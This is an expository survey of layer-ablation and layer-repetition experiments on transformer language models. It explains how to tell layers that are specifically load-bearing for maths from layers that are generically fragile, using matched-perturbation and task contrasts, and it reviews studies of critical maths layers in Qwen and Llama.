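# Distinguishing load-bearing layers from generically fragile ones in language models

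## How layers are removed, disturbed and repeated

Layer ablation and layer repetition are experiments on trained language models. In an ablation, researchers remove a layer or overwrite its output. In a repetition, they run a layer, or several consecutive layers, more than once. They then test the altered model and compare its score with that of the intact model. The experiments require no training, so they take little compute. Removing any one of a few layers damages almost every ability of the model. If a model can no longer do maths without one of those layers, that is weak evidence that the maths took place there, even though these experiments seem to offer a direct way to find out what each part of a model is for.

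### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers (3,072 in Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B model). The vectors go through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2 7B and 80 in Qwen2-72B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward part, the MLP, which processes each vector separately.

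A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel between layers that does no processing of its own. Write $h_l$ for the stream that enters layer $l$ and $f_l$ for what the layer computes from it. Then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l).$$

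The term $f_l(h_l)$ is the attention output plus the MLP output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, accordingly take the difference $h_{l+1} - h_l$ as the layer's contribution. Over a stack of $N$ layers, numbered from 0, the contributions add up:

$$h_N = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{N-1}(h_{N-1}).$$

A final step turns $h_N$ into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

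If $f_l$ is removed, the next layer receives $h_l$ instead of $h_{l+1}$. This vector has the right dimension and still contains what the earlier layers added, so the model runs without an error and often produces sensible text. The sum loses one term, and the later terms also change because every later layer receives an altered stream. A drop in the final score therefore reflects both the lost term and the changes in later layers.

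Models survive the loss of a layer in large part because each layer adds its output to the stream. Image-recognition networks tolerate the deletion of a layer if they have additive connections but not otherwise, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, suspect that the additive path lets training build many shallow sub-networks in parallel, so the model doesn't depend strongly on any single one. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, concluded from skipping and reordering layers in Llama 2 that the middle layers share one way of representing information. This may also help explain the tolerance, since a middle layer could then use the stream from a lower layer than usual. Removing the first layer, however, was catastrophic in the GPT-2 and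 Pythia models that Lad and colleagues studied.

A layer can also run twice, because its output has the same shape as its input and can go straight back in:

$$h' = h_l + f_l(h_l), \qquad h'' = h' + f_l(h').$$

On the second pass, $f_l$ acts on $h'$ instead of $h_l$, so repeating the layer does not simply double its contribution. Layer $l$ never received this kind of input in training, so the altered model runs but may not perform well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that plain repetition usually lowers accuracy.

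### Ways of disturbing a layer

The common interventions differ in what they add to the stream in place of $f_l(h_l)$. The last column gives a worked example of each, using an invented stream of two numbers, with $h_l = (2, 1)$ and $f_l(h_l) = (0.5, -0.8)$.

| Intervention | What the layer adds to the stream | Example of $h_{l+1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | Its normal output | (2.5, 0.2) |
| Skipping | Nothing | (2, 1) |
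| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | (2, 1) |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over many reference inputs, here (0.4, −0.1) | (2.4, 0.9) |
| Resample ablation | Its output on some other input, here (−0.3, 0.6) | (1.7, 1.6) |
| Added noise | Its normal output plus a random vector, here (0.1, −0.2) | (2.6, 0.0) |

Skipping a whole layer has the same effect as zero-ablating it. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, replace the layer's output with its input, while Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all of the layer's attention and MLP weights to zero, which leaves only the additive path. The two methods differ when the target is smaller than a layer. Falcon-H1, one of the models that Borobia and colleagues tested, computes attention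 and a second mechanism in parallel inside each layer and adds both results to the stream, so zeroing one leaves the other active.

Mean ablation needs a set of reference inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses 20,000 samples and takes a separate average for each token position. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead average over altered versions of the task's own prompts. For two-digit addition, the altered version of a prompt is another sum in the same format, so the average keeps the form of an addition problem but loses the particular numbers. Resample ablation can use the same altered prompts one at a time. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that harms the model's predictions least. The choice of method affects the result, partly because writing zeros can push later layers outside their usual range of inputs, as *Extracting Interpretable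 Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out.

Some researchers add noise to the token vectors before the first layer, and others add it to the stream at a chosen depth. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, a study of repetition, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) replaced the change made by an extra pass with random noise of the same size. This is an early example of a matched control, a comparison disturbance that equals the tested one in some stated respect, here its size.

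### Execution paths

Repetition is easiest to follow as a list of layers in the order they run. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) gives the example of block repetition below, for a nine-layer model whose layers 2 to 6 run a second time.

| Change to a nine-layer model | Execution path |
|---|---|
| None | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Skip layer 4 | 0 1 2 3 5 6 7 8 |
| Repeat layer 4 | 0 1 2 3 4 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Repeat layers 2 to 6 as a block | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
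| Repeat each of layers 2 to 6 in turn | 0 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 5 5 6 6 7 8 |
| Put copies of layer 4 in place of layers 2 to 6 | 0 1 4 4 4 4 4 7 8 |

In the block version there is one unfamiliar junction, where the output of layer 6 enters layer 2. Training only ever gave layer 2 the output of layer 1. When each layer repeats in turn there are five smaller irregularities, one for each layer that receives its own output. Chen and colleagues call the two arrangements block mode and layer mode. For a window from layer $a$ to layer $b$ with $K$ passes, and with $L_i$ for the whole step $h \mapsto h + f_i(h)$, they are

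$$(L_b \circ \cdots \circ L_a)^K \quad \text{and} \quad L_b^K \circ \cdots \circ L_a^K.$$

The last row of the table is a different operation, although Sun and colleagues call it "Middle Repeat". It runs layer 4 five times and also removes layers 2, 3, 5 and 6, so any harm may come from the missing layers as much as from the repeated one.

Ng labels a repeated block with a pair $(i, j)$, where $i$ is the first layer in the block and $j$ is the first layer *after* it, so the nine-layer example, which repeats layers 2 to 6, is (2, 7). Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, uses the same convention, so (33, 34) means one extra pass through layer 33 alone. A model with $N$ layers has $N(N+1)/2$ possible blocks, which gives 45 for nine layers and 3,240 for the 80 layers of Qwen2-72B. Ng searched for the best block in Qwen2-72B and chose layers 45 to 51.

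Repeating layers adds computation but no new weights. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) estimates that a second pass through $m$ of $N$ layers multiplies the computation per token by about $(N+m)/N$. This factor is 14/9 (about 1.56) for the nine-layer example and 87/80 (about 1.09) for Ng's block.

### Scores, perplexity and chance

Most of the experiments report accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right, and measure the effect of an intervention as the intact model's accuracy minus the altered model's. Multiple-choice tests are often scored from the probabilities that the model gives to the options, without the model writing an answer. Lys and colleagues, for instance, adjust each option's probability for the option's length and take the option with the highest result as the model's answer. On other tests, the model writes out its answer, and a program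 extracts it and compares it with the correct one.

Language models usually answer maths problems with chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before the result. The model runs through its layers once for each token it writes, with the text so far as input, so a disturbed layer affects every token of the written solution, including the final number. Ng's maths questions don't allow written working. For example, the model has to give the cube root of 74,088,893,247 to the nearest whole number (4,200) directly, so it must do the calculation in the few passes that produce the digits. A layer that matters under one of these conditions need not matter under the other.

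Perplexity needs no questions. It measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and it is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. Borobia and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.03 for the intact Qwen3.5-0.8B, which gives a perplexity of 7.6. The model is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.6 equally likely ones.

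Accuracy has a floor that perplexity lacks. On a test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, the chance level. Where the model must write out a number, chance is close to zero. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 layers, 18 with a form of attention that needs less computation and 6 with full attention. On MMLU, a four-option test that covers 57 subjects, it scored 48.9% intact, 25.0% without the 18 layers and 21.4% without the 6. On maths word problems, either removal reduced its score from 35% to zero. The two removals look about equally bad by accuracy, but perplexity was 268,337 without the 18 layers and 625 without the 6. Once both scores have fallen to about chance level, accuracy can no longer separate the two conditions, which is known as a floor effect.

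Chance levels also make tests harder to compare. A fall from 49% to 25% is a total loss on a four-option test but a partial loss on a test with written answers. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each benchmark so that 0 is the score expected from random guessing and 1 is the intact model's score.

A few benchmarks recur in this research. Two test maths: GSM8K has grade-school word problems that take several steps each, and MATH-500 has 500 harder problems from mathematics competitions. Nepal and colleagues compare both with TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. MMLU-Pro and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) mix subjects and skills. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, which lowers the chance level to around 10%. BBH has 23 kinds of task, including logic puzzles and reasoning about dates, and its chance level varies by task. Test descriptions often give a number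 of "shots", which are solved examples that the prompt includes before the real question.

### Arithmetic and upkeep

Suppose a model has to add 47 and 63 to solve a word problem. One layer performs a step of the addition, such as carrying the 1 from the units to the tens. Another does no arithmetic but clears out old content or rescales the residual stream so that later layers can use it. The model gets the sum wrong if either layer is removed, in the first case because a step of the addition is missing and in the second because later layers receive a stream they cannot use. Either removal may ruin the model's GSM8K score.

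The second kind of layer is a simplification, but it has some evidence behind it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and MLP neurons perform "memory management" by reading what another layer has written and adding its negative, which erases it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, estimates that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of what it received, the same whatever the model is about to predict, and interprets this as keeping the stream in order. Oskin's main measurements come from a twelve-layer model on ordinary text, so they do not establish how work is divided among a large model's layers on a maths problem. They do make it plausible that such upkeep is a large share of what layers do and of what an ablation removes.

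A layer of the first kind is load-bearing for maths because the task depends on its particular computation. A layer of the second kind may only be generically fragile, meaning that almost any sufficiently large disturbance there harms almost every task. Li and Subramani raise the same concern, that a component may be critical for one task only because it is critical for all of them. In the example above, the model should still be able to name the capital of France after the carry is removed, but probably not after the upkeep is removed. A maths score alone cannot show which of the two was removed.

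## What would make a layer load-bearing and not merely fragile

To tell whether a layer does arithmetic or supports the model's general functioning, researchers need at least three scores besides maths accuracy with the layer removed. They need maths accuracy with the same layer disturbed in some other way, and accuracy on a second task both with the layer removed and with it disturbed in that other way.

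### Damage and two contrasts

Write $D(l, T, p)$ for the damage, meaning the accuracy that a model loses on task $T$ when researchers apply perturbation $p$ at layer $l$:

$$D(l, T, p) = \text{acc}(T) - \text{acc}(T \text{ with } p \text{ at } l).$$

Deleting a layer can improve a model's performance, in which case the damage is negative. *TELL-TALE* (2025), a study of which layers to delete for a given task, reports that a Llama model does better on GSM8K-Hard without its layer 3.

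The *perturbation contrast* compares removal with a matched disturbance at the same layer, such as random noise as large as the layer's normal output:

$$D(l, T, \text{removal}) - D(l, T, \text{matched}).$$

The *task contrast* compares the target task with a comparison task $T'$:

$$D(l, T, \text{removal}) - D(l, T', \text{removal}).$$

A layer is load-bearing for a particular task $T$ if removing it does substantial damage and both contrasts are clearly positive. It is generically fragile if $D$ is large for almost every task and almost every perturbation above some size. A claim of generic fragility has to include that size, because strong enough noise at any layer will ruin the model's output.

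Li and Subramani use similar contrasts for circuits, which are sets of components that a search method identifies as important for a task. They compare the damage from removing a task's circuit with the damage from removing random components of the same number and type. They also compare it with the average damage to the same task from removing other tasks' circuits, and call this difference the specificity gap. Removing circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks did more damage than removing random components on most tasks, but under the main search method the specificity gap was only 0.7 points, compared with 29.4 points for circuits made of single neurons.

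### Four invented layers

Suppose a model scores 80% on both a maths test and a facts test. Both tests require written answers, so guessing scores close to zero. The table gives invented accuracies (in %) after researchers disturb one of four layers, along with the contrasts for maths (in points).

| Layer | Maths, removal | Maths, matched noise | Facts, removal | Facts, matched noise | Perturbation contrast | Task contrast |
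|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 20 | 22 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Removing layer A, B or C leaves the model with the same maths accuracy. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) interprets layers whose ablation causes large drops on GSM8K and MATH-500 as functionally critical for reasoning, and all three would qualify. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) describes a test that adds random noise at one layer at a time and treats the lost accuracy as the layer's causal contribution to correct reasoning. On the invented model, that test would be a worse guide than removal, because it would select A and C and miss B, the only layer with good evidence of a role in maths.

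**Layer A** is generically fragile. Its scores don't link it to maths in particular, but they don't rule out a link, since a layer that does both upkeep and arithmetic could produce the same scores. Layer 0 of Qwen3.5-0.8B is probably a real example. Borobia and colleagues ran five trials on this model, removing six random layers in each. Perplexity on ordinary text was 204,370 in the one trial that removed layer 0 and averaged 350 in the other four. Early layers also matter for tasks without any maths. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that removing early layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, by up to 30 points, while removing middle or late layers had almost no effect.

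**Layer B** is load-bearing for maths, at least in comparison with facts. The closest real examples involve attention heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K performance by 40.6% and general performance by 1%. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K performance by about 6%. Because this control removes different heads, it shows that the selected heads are unusual, but not whether disturbing them in another way would do the same harm. Comparing with random heads can still change the conclusion. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3, removing heads with an identified role in logic problems hurt accuracy far more than removing random heads. Mistral's accuracy fell sharply in both conditions, so the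 drop from removing its selected heads was not evidence that they had a special role.

**Layer C** is harder to interpret because its row shows only that maths is sensitive to disturbance at this depth. The layer may contribute nothing to maths. A written solution runs to many tokens and one wrong digit spoils it, so any disturbance here might ruin maths and leave short factual answers intact. But maths may also need the layer. If the layer writes the carried 1 into the residual stream, noise as large as its own output could make the 1 unreadable. Noise would then do as much damage as removing the layer, because the 1 is lost either way.

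Researchers who study brain injuries have the same difficulty. They call it a single dissociation when a lesion disrupts one function and spares another. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) write in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that a single dissociation cannot show whether the deficit comes from a specific process or from more general impairment. They consider a double dissociation, which adds a second lesion with the opposite pattern, better but still fallible. Here, finding another layer whose removal harms facts and spares maths would show that maths is not the more delicate task at every depth, although it could still be at layer C.

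The best-known claim about maths layers has this problem. Nepal and colleagues found that removing the most critical layers of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B lowered maths accuracy by 60–80%, while the largest drops on the factual test TriviaQA were 10–30%. They concluded that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers. But they did not test a matched disturbance for comparison, so those layers could be like either B or C.

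**Layer D** looks unused, but later layers may be compensating for its removal, or other layers may be able to do the same work. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a model with a block of logic-like units in every layer. Removing a single deep block raised perplexity by only 1 to 6. Removing all the blocks raised the loss by 5.16 nats, well above the sum of the separate increases, about 3.5 nats. By the end of training, removing an equal number of random ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint effect is not specific to the logic units. The comparison still shows that removing blocks one at a time can understate how much the model relies on them.

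A perturbation may also do no damage because it removes almost nothing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example from Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Across inputs, activations in layer 23 varied no more along the tested direction than along a random one, so we can't conclude anything from the fact that erasing it did no damage.

The table leaves out components that survive matched disturbances, as B does, but that every task needs. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports a small set of "keystone neurons" whose removal makes performance collapse on all the benchmarks tested. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random removal had to reach nearly 10% of all neurons before accuracy on four benchmarks fell to zero. The harm depends on the keystone neurons' particular contribution, so they are not generically fragile, but they aren't load-bearing for one task in particular either.

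The perturbation contrast for the target task minus the perturbation contrast for the comparison task separates B from all the other patterns. It is 60 for layer B, 2 for C, and 0 for A, D and a component that every task needs. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes a design with the same logic. It zeroes features in the model's activity linked to grammatical errors, and compares the result with zeroing equally many random features. At the same layer, the selected features must matter more than random ones for ungrammatical sentences, but no more than random ones for well-formed sentences. The gap between the two kinds of sentence must also be larger than it is under random removal. The method requires scores above the floor. If the invented tests had five options each, chance level would be 20%, and all four scores for layer A might hide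 real differences.

### The inference as a list of premises

The argument from "removing this layer ruins maths" to "mathematical reasoning occurs in this layer" needs six premises:

1. The drop is large.
2. An equal disturbance of the layer does not cause it.
3. Comparable tasks survive.
4. The output is still readable.
5. Later layers neither hide nor amplify the effect.
6. A needed layer is where the reasoning occurs.

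A drop in accuracy may be too small to distinguish from chance. Borobia and colleagues used only 50 GSM8K questions in some conditions. With 50 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will score at least 6 points above or below that in over a third of runs. Picking the layer with the largest drop out of 32 adds to the problem, because chance will often have enlarged that drop. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, avoided this by choosing heads on half of the examples and measuring their effect on the other half.

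A layer's identity may not matter if an equal disturbance to other layers does the same damage. Borobia and colleagues removed the 18 linear-attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which left an average accuracy of 20.2% over five tests. When they removed 18 random layers instead, the average was 19.9%. Both averages are so low that a floor effect could explain the match. Perplexity was unexpectedly higher after the random removals, averaging about 1.7 million, more than six times its value after the targeted removal.

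Whether a layer looks specific to one task depends on which other tasks researchers test. Nepal and colleagues name layer 23 as the critical maths layer in Qwen 2.5-7B. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from the instruction-tuned version of this model. Without layer 23, it made many more errors in matching parentheses when it wrote code, while summarisation stayed largely stable under most single-layer removals. Layer 23 therefore looks specific to maths when compared with trivia or summarisation, but not when compared with code. Huang found a similar problem with five attention heads in GPT-2 small. Removing them harmed word copying more than removing any of 1,000 random sets of five heads. But about 8% of the random sets matched them in how much more they harmed copying than arithmetic, and in a larger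 rerun about 27% did.

Unreadable output would make the score misleading. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, trained adapters, small add-ons to a model's weights, to help models cope with misspelt questions. One variant seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, but the scoring had counted cut-off solutions as empty. When the models had enough room to finish their solutions, the same adapter *lowered* accuracy by 3.5 points. The maths result at layer 23 seems safer, judging by a sample answer that Nepal and colleagues print. The question is how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly works out 0.4 pages per minute and sets up 120/0.4, but then gives the result as 2,400 instead of 300. The text is fluent and the arithmetic is wrong, although a single sample can't show how typical this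 is.

Later layers can hide an effect, as they may for layer D, or make it bigger. Labiosa and colleagues put their adapters in different groups of neighbouring layers and measured how much the model's internal states changed on correctly spelt questions. The states changed at the adapted layers and stayed changed in every layer after them. In all four models measured, the total change was largest for the earliest groups. Removing a layer is different from adding an adapter, but it could easily have the same result. An early layer might then appear more important than a late one only because more layers receive its altered output.

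The last premise can fail even if all the others hold. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari console, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, just as disabling layer B stops only maths. Yet engineers know that these transistors form parts of simple circuits such as adders, and that none is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from lowest to highest: correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Good results on both contrasts support a specific causal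 contribution, but the claim that a layer does the reasoning is about its mechanistic role.

### Layers that are both

A layer can be both fragile and load-bearing. Imagine a fifth layer, E, in the same invented model. Matched noise lowers both test scores from 80% to 45%, while removal lowers facts to 45% and maths to 10%. The layer is fragile because either disturbance lowers both scores by at least 35 points. Removal also lowers maths by 35 points more than noise does, and by 35 points more than it lowers facts. Both contrasts are therefore 35 points, so the layer is also load-bearing for maths.

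Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, measure the two properties separately, for a practical purpose. They want to know when a reasoning model that has stated an answer can safely stop writing. They briefly zero selected MLP units in the last layers and record the stop margin, which is the model's score for stopping minus its score for the best alternative. They do the same with two random sets of equally many units in the same layers. If $h_B$ is the undisturbed margin, $h_T$ the margin with the selected units off, and $h_{R_1}$ and $h_{R_2}$ the margins with the random sets off, then

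$$c = h_T - \max(h_{R_1}, h_{R_2}), \qquad d = \max_i |h_{R_i} - h_B|.$$

Here $c$ is a perturbation contrast and $d$ measures general sensitivity. In the version for maths problems, a model that still favours continuing may stop early only if $c$ is at least 6 and $d$ is at most 0.75. Qi and Jiang reject a state with a high $d$ even if $c$ is large, because they do not trust a specific effect when random disturbances also have a strong effect. Their rule would probably exclude a case like layer E. That is sensible for deciding when to stop, but a researcher studying what layer E does would miss a real effect.

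Both properties also come in degrees, so a larger drop does not always mean a more important role. *H-Probes* (2026) compares two models on GSM8K after erasing the directions that encode the hierarchical structure of a problem. The chat model lost more accuracy, but it also lost more when the researchers erased random directions, and its accuracy before any erasure was lower (76.4% against 91.0%). They concluded that the chat model's use of the structure was more fragile and more concentrated, rather than that the structure itself was stronger.

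Any cut-off between fragile and robust is therefore partly a choice. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Qi and Jiang's limit of 0.75 for $d$ allowed three early stops that made correct answers wrong, all with $c$ above 8. They lowered the limit to 0.4375 for that model, and in a new test on 256 problems, no early stop made a correct answer wrong.

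## Experiments that remove one layer at a time

### Layers that every task needs

The layers a model needs most are usually among the first, and it needs them for every task. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, called them cornerstone layers. They removed attention parts and MLPs separately from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B (which has eight alternative MLPs in each layer instead of one). In each model, the three most important components were the attention part and the MLP of layer 0, and the MLP of one other early layer. Removing one of these lowered accuracy by an average of 29.3% in Llama 3 8B, 36.7% in Llama 3 70B and 23.5% in Mixtral, and usually reduced the Llama models' accuracy to chance. Removing any other component lowered accuracy by 0.9–1.6% on average.

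Because single removals miss components that can stand in for each other, Zhang and colleagues also estimated each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing credit among players. If $P$ is the set of all $n$ components and $v(S)$ is the accuracy when only the components in $S$ are active, the Shapley value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

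The Shapley value of component $i$ is the accuracy it adds, averaged over all the combinations it could join. Interchangeable components each get credit in the combinations that lack the other. Llama 3 8B has 64 components, so an exact calculation would require testing $2^{64}$ versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues removed only neighbouring components, at most four at a time, so their estimate cannot detect a substitute elsewhere in the stack. In their estimate, the top three components accounted for 29–38% of the total value.

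In all six tests, which covered subjects such as school science and common sense, the model chose from a fixed set of answers. Cornerstone layers are good candidates for generic fragility because they matter on all six, but the experiment only removed layers and didn't disturb them in other ways. The results also don't show whether some later layer matters when a model has to write out a solution.

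### Layers that maths needs

Nepal and colleagues found layers of this kind, and their experiment is the best evidence for locating mathematical reasoning in particular layers. They removed each layer in turn from four variants of Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) and four of Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). The variants were the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by training on its output, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They tested each altered model on 1,000 GSM8K problems, the 500 problems of MATH-500 and 1,000 TriviaQA questions. With 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so sampling error can't explain the large drops.

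In the Qwen models, removing layer 23 caused the largest drop, and removing nearby layers caused smaller ones. In the Llama models, the main drops came from removing layers 15 and 18. These are the maths losses of 60–80% mentioned earlier, and the same layers stood out at all five difficulty levels and in all seven subject categories of MATH-500. One version of the paper's abstract says that factual recall has no critical layers, while Nepal and colleagues mention only "relatively smaller drops" in the NeurIPS version. The second wording is more accurate, since removing a layer reduced TriviaQA performance by up to 30%. The comparison with maths may also be unequal, because TriviaQA answers are only a few words long.

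The critical layers were largely the same in all four variants of each model. Nepal and colleagues concluded that pre-training creates these layers and later training leaves them in place. The agreement shows that the drops are repeatable. But variants of one model share most of their training, and a layer that is merely fragile in the base model would probably stay fragile in the others, so the agreement doesn't favour either interpretation.

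Fluent but wrong answers are better evidence that something to do with maths is missing. One example is Qwen's wrong division in the reading-speed problem. Llama made similar errors on the same problem without layer 15. Its plan was sound, but it got both divisions wrong. It calculated 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5, correctly multiplied 120 by 4, and then divided 480 by 60 to get 96 instead of 8.

Nepal and colleagues also zeroed the attention part and the MLP of each layer separately in the instruction-tuned models. At Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, both parts contributed to the damage. At Llama's layer 18, removing the MLP did about as much harm as removing the whole layer, while removing the attention part did very little. Some disturbances at layer 18 therefore do little harm to maths performance. But the comparison isn't matched, because the attention part may add a much smaller vector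 to the residual stream than the MLP does.

The earliest layers behaved like cornerstone layers. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or the first two layers from Llama, left the models unable to write coherent text, probably because every later layer depends on what these layers produce. If Nepal and colleagues had looked only for the largest drop in maths performance, they would have picked these layers too.

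To find out what the critical layers do, they examined how tokens group together at each depth. They ran one long prompt of 14 MATH-500 problems with solutions through each model and sorted the token vectors at each layer into 50 clusters. They then compared each layer's clusters with those at layer 0 by normalised mutual information:

$$\text{NMI}(A, B) = \frac{I(A, B)}{\bigl(H(A) + H(B)\bigr)/2}.$$

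Here $A$ and $B$ are the two clusterings, $I$ is the information they share and $H$ is the entropy of each. The score is 1 if the clusterings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. On the maths prompt, the score fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, and these ranges contain the critical layers. It hardly fell on a prompt of 20 trivia questions with answers. Nepal and colleagues suggest that early layers group similar tokens, such as numbers with numbers, and that reasoning requires the model to relate tokens of different kinds.

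They call this analysis exploratory, and it adds little to the case for localisation. The trivia prompt has fewer kinds of token to mix, as they point out, so its flat curve may have nothing to do with reasoning. Each comparison is with layer 0, so a low value at layer 23 reflects everything that layers 1 to 23 have done. A layer can also change the vectors a lot without the model needing it. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* found that, across a range of models, cosine similarity, which measures how closely a layer's output points in the same direction as its input, often had only a weak or moderate correlation with the performance lost when the layer was removed.

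The experiment provides strong evidence of a large drop in performance and compares it with the effect on one other task. Sample answers suggest that the output stays readable. The experiment does not include a matched disturbance for comparison or test whether later layers hide or amplify the damage.

### Later tests of the same layers

The only published re-test of Qwen's layer 23 seems to come from the same group. Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and from Mistral-7B. They again found sharp drops in scores on GSM8K, and also on HumanEval+, a coding test. The layers whose removal caused the drops varied between models and between the two tests.

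They also measured fluency over many answers by counting repeated four-token sequences and comparing the model's answers with one another. Near the sharp score drops in Qwen and Llama, the text remained largely fluent. Removing layer 2 from Qwen made the text repetitive and lowered the score. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made the text much more repetitive without lowering the scores, because the model gave a valid answer before rambling on. Removing a layer can therefore damage fluency or accuracy without damaging the other, and the GSM8K drops near layer 23 are not just a side effect of garbled output.

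Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the drops come only from small errors adding up over a long solution. They gave the models 200 short problems, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, so the removal impairs arithmetic even without a long solution. However, they did not test matched noise in those layers.

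It is less clear that only arithmetic fails. In a later check, Shrestha and colleagues removed seven layers from Qwen, partly retrained it, and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact model and 100 from the altered one. Logic-only errors made up 67 of the intact model's wrong answers and 66 of the altered model's, while arithmetic-only errors rose from 14 to 23. They took this as a shift towards calculation errors. But the altered model also got many more questions wrong, with roughly 29% accuracy compared with 89% for the intact model. Per 100 questions *asked*, logic-only errors rose from about 7 to about 47, and arithmetic-only errors from between 1 and 2 to about 16. The model therefore lost far more than arithmetic in this experiment, although removing seven layers is much harsher than removing one.

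*When Less is More*, a study from January 2026, provides some independent support for Llama's critical layers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly when intact, 11% without layer 15 and 10% without layer 18. Removing layer 13 also reduced its score to 10%. Removing any single layer from 2 to 18 lowered accuracy by at least 14 percentage points, so the drops were less concentrated than in the experiment by Nepal and colleagues.

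The closest thing to a rebuttal is *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026), which studied attention heads and neurons in four Qwen-based models, including two of the eight that Nepal and colleagues used. It found that the part of a component's importance specific to reasoning was no larger than the noise in the measurement. Protecting the supposedly reasoning-specific components during pruning also led to worse performance than protecting the generally important ones. These results don't test layer 23 as a whole, but they suggest that much of what a model needs for reasoning is also what it needs for other tasks.

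### How the important depth moves

*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* shows how much the result of a removal experiment can depend on scoring. The study removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored MMLU in three ways. Two used the probabilities the model gave to the available answers, and the third had the model write its answer. With the probability scores, removing the earliest layers caused nearly all the damage. When the models wrote their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops. Only the scoring differed, so a layer that appears to matter for knowledge may instead matter for writing an answer.

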